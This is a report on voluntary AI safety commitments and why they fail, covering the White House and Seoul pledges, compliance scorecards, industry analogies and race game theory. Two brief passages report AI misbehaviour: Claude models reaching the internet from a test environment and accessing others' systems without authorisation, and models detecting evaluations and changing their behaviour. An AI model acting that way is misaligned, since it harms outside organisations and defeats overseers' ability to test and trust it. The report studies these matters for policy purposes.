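# Planning for the failure of voluntary AI safety commitments

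## What are governments counting on when they ask AI companies to make promises?

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by technology companies to test, secure and, if necessary, hold back their frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. No law requires companies to make or keep these promises. The promises concern the dangers that worry governments most: that these models could help someone build a biological weapon, could carry out cyberattacks, or could escape human control. Since 2023, the US federal government and the hosts of the international AI summits have relied mainly on such promises, although some places, including several US states, have binding rules.

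Planning for the failure of these promises means deciding beforehand what a government or company will do if that happens. This requires some idea of what the companies promised and what governments expected in return.

### From the White House to Seoul and back

The first of these promises came in July 2023, when President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They made eight commitments, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, known as red-teaming. They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model,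 which a thief could copy and run), reward outsiders who found flaws, help users recognise AI-made images and sound, and publish reports on what each major new model could and could not do. Finally, they promised to share information about risks, research harms to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where the promises mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful than any then on the market. The companies meant the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, because the administration regarded them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House called the pledges a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Biden issued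 an executive order on AI in October 2023, but President Trump revoked it after he took office.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including firms from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would set thresholds at which the risk from a model became intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and publish the result before a further summit in France. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The text also let companies change their approach later if they explained why in public.

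In response, companies published frontier safety policies, which are their own rules for testing and safeguarding their most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had introduced the idea a year earlier, in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. METR later counted twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* summarises it as a voluntary promise of internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. The signatories accepted their first deadlines under the accord on 3 December, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

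Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, noted that the accord closely echoes the 2023 agreement, but the expectations around it are different. Biden's officials wanted the promises to hold while laws were being written. The law firm Crowell & Moring observed in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the accord allows only that codification may make sense "over time". Congress was still considering a bill with many of the same principles. The 2026 promises may therefore have to hold for much longer, and for far more capable models.

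### How an if-then commitment works

Many frontier safety policies are built around if-then commitments, in which a company promises that if a model shows a specified capability, it will delay the model until specified safeguards are in place. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, worked through one example in a 2024 primer.

The capability in the example is expert advice on weapons. A model crosses the tripwire if it could coach a malicious person with no relevant training to a substantial chance (say, more than 10 per cent) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The example assumes that this person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare.

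Nobody can run the most direct test, which would have novices try to build real weapons, some with the model's help and some without. Researchers can approximate it by giving volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but that is slow and expensive. The usual test in 2024 was simply to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that cannot answer the easy questions is unlikely to manage the coaching, so a poor score is some evidence of safety, but a good score shows little except that the company needs a harder test. Even a poor score can mislead, since the same model may do better with other prompts, further training or extra tools. A careful company therefore leaves a buffer and acts when its tests suggest that the model is near the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

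The safeguard requires the company to offer the model to users only in a form that reliably prevents even a determined person from extracting the advice, which a red team checks by trying to extract it. The company must also store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's trained refusals. A company that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, that probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

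People can agree to this design while disagreeing about nearly everything else, including when or whether the dangerous capability will arrive, because safeguards are required only once it does. Until then, companies pay for little beyond the tests. Its weakness as a promise is that the company judges what counts as a substantial chance, whether the testers tried hard enough, and whether the safeguards suffice. Early policies varied in how much they left to the company's judgement. OpenAI's first version tied its two highest levels of danger to set consequences, while Google DeepMind's left the choice of safeguard to be made case by case. The Carnegie primer also allows for an escape clause, under which a company may stop complying if a rival without such rules is close to building more capable models.

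### Why governments ask instead of ordering

The most obvious reason to ask for promises is speed. The seven companies took on their commitments immediately in July 2023, while the executive order took another three months, and Congress has still not passed the legislation that Biden's officials said they would pursue. According to Sanger, both presidents started from the premise that federal rules could not keep up with the pace of new models.

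Governments also lacked AI specialists. In July 2024, when Apple joined the fifteen earlier signatories, the White House reported that a nine-month campaign to recruit such specialists had led to just over 200 hires across the federal government. The institute meant to test new models was a small unit inside the Commerce Department.

Another concern is that a bad rule is hard to change once it becomes law. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025), Wildeford gives the example of the National Environmental Policy Act, a US law whose reviews can take more than four or five years and have stalled clean-energy projects that an environmental law ought to favour. He argues that good rules are hard to write in advance in any field, and that in AI neither the harms nor the remedies are well understood yet. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission,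 also worries that companies will use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that serve as a "moat" against competitors, as the law firm Baker Botts reported in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

The last reason is competition with other countries. Trump sees leadership in AI as a contest with China and light regulation as a way to stay ahead, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that on the day of the accord he promised never to "stifle" the technology and added that "we're leading by a lot". Slow legislatures, thin staffing and immature science are reasons to wait that weaken as agencies hire and researchers learn, whereas a race with China is a reason not to legislate at all while it lasts.

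### The argument over first steps

The case for voluntary promises is stronger than critics tend to allow. According to Wildeford, aviation safety grew out of practices that airlines first adopted voluntarily and that regulators later wrote into law, once it was clear which ones worked. Promises can also gain legal force through the courts, which often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. A safeguard that becomes common practice may therefore become the standard for every company, though that standard could presumably weaken if the whole industry relaxed together. A public promise also gives journalists, employees and officials something to hold the company to.

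The defenders differ on what they hope this process will produce. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security called the 2023 pledges a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, CNAS, 2023). Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard of self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026).

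Critics of voluntary commitments point out that a company can withdraw at any time, for any reason, and may face no penalty. Companies that cut corners also gain ground on rivals that do not. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that pledges without regulators to follow them up will never work, "because it hasn't worked before" (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). Sanger compares AI with other industries, noting that drug companies do not approve their own drugs and Boeing does not certify its own aircraft.

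Wildeford, who supports voluntary commitments, raises what may be the most serious objection to relying on them. Aviation had decades to turn habits into rules, and other industries learned from their disasters. Pennsylvania, for example, passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapse killed 78 people in 1911. If an AI failure could be global and sudden, there may be no similar chance to learn from it.

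The two camps disagree less than they seem to about the limits of voluntary commitments. The Carnegie primer, written to promote if-then commitments, warns that voluntary ones should not be expected to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. Ben Buchanan, who helped to write the 2023 pledge and has since consulted for Anthropic and other firms, told Sanger that its drafters knew pledges alone would not be enough. Apart from those who see self-regulation as the end goal, the camps mostly disagree about whether the second step will come before it is badly needed. The American record is not encouraging, since three years after the first step the federal government took another like it instead of moving on to the second. This is weak evidence of how faithfully the companies behaved in the meantime, which has to be measured separately.

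### Five ways a promise can fail

"Failure" covers several different events, and they call for different responses.

1. The company does not perform the promise. Four developers agreed in 2023 to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release, and by late April 2024 three of them had reportedly not given that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.
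2. The company complies only nominally, meeting the wording of the promise without achieving its purpose. IBM signed the Seoul commitments and then summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a new safety framework, as METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* recorded in March 2025; a strict reader might call this plain non-performance.
3. The company openly withdraws the promise. In early 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.
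4. One company defects while others hold to the restraint, or never signs in the first place. Google and Meta were absent from the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration that Anthropic, OpenAI and eight other companies backed in November 2026, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.
5. The company keeps the promise and it proves insufficient. Anthropic ran the kind of tests it had promised, and reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from the test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation.

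A government that watches only for broken promises will miss many of the ways voluntary commitments fail. Google itself announced that it had changed its policy. Meta never signed the declaration, so it cannot breach it. And if a company does everything it promised, the government has no breach to punish, however bad the result.

### Forecast, scenario, plan

People who prepare for such failures use three tools that are easy to confuse. A forecast is an estimate of how likely something is. A scenario is a description of a possible future, written without any claim that it is likely. A contingency plan is a decision made in advance about who will do what, and with what authority, if the expected outcome does not happen.

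Under the accord, each signatory promises to hire an external auditor. A forecaster might give a 15 per cent chance (an invented figure) that Congress will make such audits compulsory by the end of 2027, a prediction anyone can check when the date comes. A scenario writer might suppose that two companies hire auditors and then refuse them access to models in training, in the same month as a serious cyberattack. Even if this never happens, the scenario is useful if it exposes a gap. Under a contingency plan, a particular official asks each company on a fixed date for proof that its auditor has started work. She knows which legal power she can use if no proof comes, and someone is assigned to replace her if she is away.

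None of these can replace another. A low probability is a poor reason to have no plan when the harm would be great, and a vivid scenario isn't evidence that the event is coming. But they can be used together. The Carnegie primer describes a company that forecasts when its models will reach a tripwire and then staffs its security team to be ready by that date.

An if-then commitment is a contingency plan, since the company decides in advance what it will do if a model proves dangerous. The Seoul text contains no equivalent plan for governments to follow if a company passes its own threshold and carries on, and the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism either. In both cases governments were counting on the companies to recognise when the condition had been met and then to do what they had promised.

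## How well have voluntary safety promises been kept?

AI companies have kept easy promises more reliably than demanding ones. All the companies that signed the White House pledges describe what their models can do, which also helps sell the models, but few have shown the public how they protect model weights from theft. Most of the evidence comes from documents the companies chose to publish, so researchers know much more about what companies disclose than about what they do. Older industries have longer records, which sometimes show whether a promise reduced the harm it was meant to address.

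### Scoring the White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest check of the 2023 pledges. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the pledges, and scores all 16 signatories on each. For example, it splits the promise to protect model weights into three indicators: whether a company secures the place where it keeps the weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it.

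A company earned a point only if the researchers found a document it had published by 31 December 2024 showing that it had done what the indicator required. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6 per cent of them and settled the rest with their colleagues. Much of the disagreement arose because the pledges were vague. For example, nobody had defined what a company must do to have "protected children".

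The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 76.7 per cent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13.3 per cent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, against 44.6 per cent for the eight that joined that September. A two-month head start can hardly explain the gap, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges suited the first group's business better. If so, the high scores may partly reflect things those companies would have done anyway. The study cannot distinguish these from things they did because of the pledges.

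Companies scored especially poorly on model weight security. Wang and colleagues' abstract gives an average of 17 per cent, with 11 companies at zero, but their detailed table shows an average of 23 per cent, with 10 at zero. The whole difference is due to Palantir, which gets no points in the abstract's figures and full marks in the table. The overall average of 53.3 per cent is correct only if Palantir's points are included, so 23 per cent is probably the right figure.

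A company that scored zero here may still have guarded its weights. The companies never promised to publish their security arrangements, and a detailed description could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to tell the public anything, so silence on that one is much stronger evidence of a broken promise. The companies had agreed to publish safety evaluations of major new models, but the researchers found them from only five of the 16: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some of the others may still have kept the pledge, because it applied only to models more powerful than earlier ones, and they may not have released any.

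High scores can mislead too. Companies did best on marking AI-generated images and sound, with an average of 92 per cent, partly because the researchers gave full credit to companies that made neither. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way. Every company also earned a point for belonging to the same government-run consortium. The researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

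The most worrying result for a government may be that only two of the 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, earned the point for sharing non-public information with government. Both earned it by giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. On this evidence, officials who expected the pledges to give them early warning of dangerous capabilities would have received it only from those two companies. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues rejected the claim because they read the commitment as requiring more than public disclosure.

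### Who published a safety policy?

The Seoul commitments required each signatory to publish a safety policy by the Paris summit of February 2025. Trackers differ on how many did, although this requirement looks relatively easy to check. This is partly because the UK and Republic of Korea governments added more companies to the original sixteen on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline, and later trackers count twenty signatories.

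In March 2025, METR listed seven signatories that had not published a policy. NVIDIA had published one by December, leaving 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight defaulters, including all three Chinese signatories. The two extra companies are almost certainly IBM, which summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, which published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists both separately. By the stricter count, 12 of the 20 companies did what they had promised.

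An even stricter test is whether a policy contains everything the Seoul text requires. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, applied this test just after the deadline and concluded that most of the original sixteen companies had fallen short on at least one component. It named Meta and xAI as well as Mistral, although METR's March list includes a policy from Meta and a draft from xAI.

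In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no published framework from Mistral or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The frameworks they had promised were by then well over a year overdue.

### What do the published policies commit companies to?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the twelve published policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 per cent. Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The researchers deliberately set a high bar, so the low scores partly reflect how young the field is. The field's youth is a weaker explanation for the differences between companies. A company that copied the best existing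 practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

The companies lost many points for vague wording. Most policies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. This also makes compliance hard to measure, since a company that promises only to consider a pause can hardly break its promise. Several policies measure risk relative to what competitors have already released, which could let standards slip across the industry. Seven of the twelve policies give internal auditors no role.

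The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has an index for which seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the best grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index measures more than whether companies keep their promises. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, perhaps because careful companies are more willing to answer, and perhaps also because their answers gave the graders more to reward. Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, told AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing them, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety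 Measures, Report Warns*.

The table puts the results of these three assessments side by side. The columns use different scales and cover different dates.

| Company | White House indicators satisfied, end of 2024 | Score for published safety policy, 2025 | Overall safety grade, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 76.7% | 20% | C |
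| Microsoft | 73.3% | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | did not sign | no policy | F |

OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places in every ranking, so their lead seems fairly robust. How high companies score depends almost entirely on the criteria used. Lower in the rankings, the order also changes with the method. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues graded only the text of the policies, and Meta's was more explicit about how it would model risks and monitor released models. Other trackers also give credit for research and for what companies publish about particular models.

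All these scores go out of date quickly because companies keep rewriting their promises. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Stelling and colleagues graded the May 2025 version, which Anthropic replaced the following February. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. A tracker that compares a company's conduct only with its current policy would record no breach in any of these cases, so noticing these changes requires keeping and comparing the old versions.

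### Late and missing safety reports

A company's handling of a particular release is easier to judge than its whole record. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and the tests it ran, until August. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed in its own framework to share evaluation results. The draft of that framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, which it released in August.

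In spring 2025, Google and OpenAI each released a model without its own safety report and defended the decision. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March without a model card and told TechCrunch that the release was experimental. It published a short card in April. In August, about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate safety report and said it was not a frontier model.

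Neither company claimed to have published the report on time. Each argued that its promise did not apply to the release, or did not apply yet. This argument has some merit, since a modest update may not need the full set of tests. But the companies decide for themselves what counts as "experimental" or "frontier", and the public has to trust their judgment without the report that would have helped to check it.

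### Three industries with longer records

AI's record covers about three years and consists mostly of paperwork. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme has a longer and better measured record. American chemical companies adopted it in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's main trade association had to accept codes of conduct covering areas such as pollution and plant safety. They reported their own progress, and for many years the association neither required outside checks nor expelled anyone for falling short.

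In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with non-members. They used federal data on individual plants' toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity and adjusting for each plant's size and line of business. Emissions fell across the industry, but members improved no faster than non-members, and probably more slowly. Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join, which suggests that some joined more for the programme's reputation than to be held to its standards.

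In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) used data from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to comparable plants outside it. In a companion study, however, they found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by roughly two-thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, a voluntary promise works best where breaking it would hurt the company even if nobody were watching.

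In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, down from about 186 grams in 1995. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made similar promises for 2009. The Commission monitored the figures and said it would propose a law if the industry missed its targets. The European manufacturers met their interim target for 2003, but progress slowed as buyers chose heavier and more powerful cars. The average new car sold in the EU in 2008 still emitted about 154 grams.

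The EU's 2009 regulation replaced the promise with a binding average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and a penalty for every gram over the limit on every car sold. By 2015 the average was about 120 grams. Emissions had fallen by roughly 1.5 per cent a year under the promise, and they fell by about 3.5 per cent a year between 2008 and 2015. The regulation was not the only cause, because the financial crisis and national car taxes also changed what people bought. The cars also improved less on the road than in the laboratory. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, the gap between official and real-world emissions grew from about 9 per cent in 2001 to around 40 per cent in 2015. The prospect of heavy fines had given manufacturers good reason to do well on the test, which did not always require building a cleaner car.

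The usual example of success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear utilities founded in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams of experienced engineers inspect and grade each plant every couple of years. The grades are not published, but the heads of all the utilities see them at a private meeting, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their potential output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s. These figures reflect reliability more than safety, though plants that break down often are rarely safe. They are also weaker evidence than King and Lenox's, because every US nuclear utility joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison.

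Joseph Rees, who studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) from the inside for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), reports that it criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the utility's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees concludes that peer pressure worked because the regulator backed it.

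### Which conditions went with success?

INPO had regular outside inspections, real consequences for poor performers and a regulator that could close a plant the same day. Responsible Care began with none of these. The carmakers had a clear target and public monitoring, but the EU was slow to act on its threat to legislate. It adopted its law eleven years after the carmakers' promise, when the main deadline had already passed.

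Research on many programmes has found broadly similar results. In *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides (2008) pooled earlier studies covering more than 30,000 US firms and found that non-participants had improved their environmental performance by 7.7 per cent more than participants. Participants did particularly badly in programmes that let them monitor themselves. Those in programmes with outside certification seem to have done no worse than non-participants, but not clearly better. In 2003, Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes and found that they tended to attract the more polluting firms unless the association was prepared to expel members.

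Certification alone looks like a weak safeguard without some penalty attached. We can't tell from this research how much each condition contributes, especially since INPO had all of them at once, but we can use it to judge the White House accord roughly. The signatories have promised outside audits, which Responsible Care lacked for years. But the accord provides no penalty for a bad audit, and the bill before Congress is a much more distant threat than an inspector who can shut a plant.

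### How far does this carry over to AI?

In one way, frontier AI resembles nuclear power more than chemicals. There are few companies, and a disaster at one could bring public anger and strict laws on the others, as Three Mile Island did. Rees's title refers to this shared danger. But most American utilities in INPO's early years had local monopolies, so a company lost little by helping another run its reactor well. AI companies compete for the same customers, staff and investors. A company might lose little by giving a rival a useful safety technique, but it could lose a great deal by slowing down while the rival carries on.

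AI systems may also be harder to inspect than reactors. An INPO engineer understood the reactor she was inspecting, and it didn't behave differently because she was there. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent AI models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. He compared six ways of overseeing AI, from algorithms used in criminal sentencing to the voluntary commitments of frontier companies, and argues that disclosure helps less as systems become more capable than their overseers. But he acknowledges that the most capable systems in his sample also have the weakest institutions, so he cannot tell whether oversight fails because the models are hard to understand or because the companies designed the oversight themselves. If it fails mainly because companies designed it, INPO's example remains useful, because institutions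 can be redesigned.

The nuclear case also casts doubt on judging a promise by how much the company makes public. INPO kept its grades secret, so a utility might have done badly on a scorecard like the one Wang and colleagues built. It mattered more that qualified people saw the evidence and that someone with power over the company learned what they had found. Publishing more documents would raise AI companies' scores, but it would improve safety less than giving a competent inspector access and a way to act on a bad result.

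The largest difference is in the available data. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a 1986 federal law required large industrial plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners had joined the programme. Without the emissions data, outsiders would have seen only that members' pollution was falling, and Responsible Care would have looked like a success. Nobody collects comparable figures for AI, such as the number of serious incidents at each company, counted the same way whether or not the company has made promises.

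## Why would a company abandon a promise it meant to keep?

A company can make a safety promise sincerely and still find good reasons to break it, because how much keeping it hurts the company depends on what rivals do. Two extra months of testing do a company little harm if its rivals take them too, but a great deal if they don't. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, separates two versions of this problem that look alike from outside but need different remedies.

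### Two versions of the same race

Suppose two AI companies have each promised to hold back any model whose safeguards aren't ready. Each must decide whether to keep its promise without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what one company gets in each case. The numbers are invented and represent everything the company cares about, including its own safety and its profits.

| The company | Its rival | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in an assurance game |
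|---|---|---|---|
| keeps | keeps | 3 | 3 |
| breaks | keeps | 4 | 2 |
| keeps | breaks | 0 | 0 |
| breaks | breaks | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company whose rival keeps the promise gets 4 points by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If the rival breaks the promise, the company gets 1 point by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. Breaking the promise always gets the company 1 more point, so both companies break it and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. Learning more about the rival doesn't help, since a company certain of its rival's good faith still gains by cheating.

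A penalty helps if the company expects to lose more than 1 from it. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, so if inspectors catch only 20 per cent of violations, the fine must exceed 5, which is more than the 4 a lone breaker wins. If each unit were worth $1 billion, the fine would have to exceed $5 billion, whereas US state AI laws set fines in the low millions. If inspectors caught 50 per cent of violations, a fine just above 2 would be enough. The penalty need not come from a court. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, suggests that companies could post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when a trigger they had declared was met.

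The only change in the assurance game is that a company that breaks the promise alone gets 2 instead of 4, because winning a reckless race is dangerous for the winner too. A company now does best by copying its rival. If it thinks the rival will keep the promise with probability p, then keeping its own promise earns 3p on average, and breaking it earns 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Keeping it is better when 3p is greater than 1 + p, so when p is above one half.

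A company in this position wants to keep its promise but may break it purely because it distrusts its rival, so it needs evidence about the rival. Suppose it puts the chance that the rival will comply at 40 per cent, and an inspector then passes the rival. Even if the inspector passes 90 per cent of companies that comply and 30 per cent of those that don't, the estimate rises to about 67 per cent. That is above the 50 per cent the company needs, so it keeps its promise without anyone paying a fine. Small penalties also help. An expected penalty of 0.4 would achieve nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the assurance game it lowers the confidence a company needs from 50 to 30 per cent.

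Trust gets harder as the number of companies grows. If one reckless company is enough to spoil the White House accord, each of its six signatories must think it more likely than not that all five others will comply. If each of those five is 85 per cent likely to comply, independently of the others, the chance that all five will comply is only 44 per cent.

Real companies also face this choice more than once. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a company that cheats gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round if its rival stops cooperating for good. Cheating then leaves the company worse off on average if the chance of another round is always above one third. The threat of retaliation can therefore deter cheating as a fine would, as long as companies can see what their rivals are doing and expect the race to continue. It won't deter a company that believes it can win a permanent lead.

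### What the race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of precaution. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. Its payoff from a rival's safe win depends on "enmity". At an enmity of 0, a rival's safe win is as good for the team as its own, and at 1 it is no better than a disaster.

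In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Each team cuts its precautions until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the greater risk of disaster if it wins. If skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each team's level of precautions is 1 divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Two teams with an enmity of 1 each choose one half, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With four such teams, the chance rises to 75 per cent. If the two teams halve their enmity, both return to full precautions.

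More surprisingly, *Racing to the Precipice* also finds that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. When two bitter enemies know each other's skill, the leader can take only as much precaution as it has lead, or the rival will overtake it. The lead in this example averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

Verification can still help despite this result, because the harmful information in this model is about capabilities, while a company in an assurance game needs to know about its rival's safeguards. A rule that made companies publish their capability test scores but let them keep their safeguards secret would reveal the harmful information and hide the information companies need.

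The race in this model does not include promises. *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) adds them. Its developers either work safely or move faster at the risk of a disaster, and over time they copy whichever strategies do well. For some levels of risk, cutting corners spreads even though everyone would be better off working safely. Punishing all risky development fixes this, but where the risk is low it also holds back work that would have done more good than harm. The researchers then let developers choose whether to pledge to work safely, and punished only those who broke the pledge. This gave good results in every short-race scenario they considered.

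Their work supports voluntary promises that carry a penalty for companies that join and then cheat. Without the penalty, a developer could take the pledge, benefit from other companies' restraint and race anyway. AI companies have mostly not made promises of this kind, and the White House accord has no penalty for cheating.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Companies find it much harder to jointly keep if-then commitments when nobody knows where the danger point is. *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, 2012) describes an experiment in which groups of volunteers received money they could contribute to avoiding a catastrophe. If a group's total fell below a threshold, everyone in it lost a lot of money. Groups that knew the threshold nearly always reached it, even when they didn't know exactly how bad the catastrophe would be,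 but cooperation collapsed when the threshold itself was uncertain.

Suppose ten people must contribute 100 between them or lose 20 each, and nine have given 10 each. The tenth pays 10 because doing so saves her 20. But if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150, her 10 cuts the chance of that loss by only ten percentage points. That is worth 2 to her, so she keeps her money, even though her contribution would have been worth 20 to the group as a whole. The other nine have the same incentive to withhold their money, so uncertainty about the threshold has turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

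Mengesha applies these experiments to frontier AI and attributes the collapse to people's doubts about what others will do. Such doubts surely make matters worse, but the tenth person in the example has none, because she knows the other nine have paid. Inspecting rivals would not change her mind, though a better estimate of the threshold might. In a second experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups often avoided the catastrophe once the range of uncertainty was narrow enough. Volunteers playing for modest sums are a rough guide to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If anything, the companies are more strongly tempted, because they are also competing for a prize.

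Anthropic has described much the same difficulty with its own thresholds. When it announced its new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it cannot make a strong case that the risk is either low or high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic put the stronger safeguards in place as a precaution, but found that it had only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act while it was uncertain about the risk.

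### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

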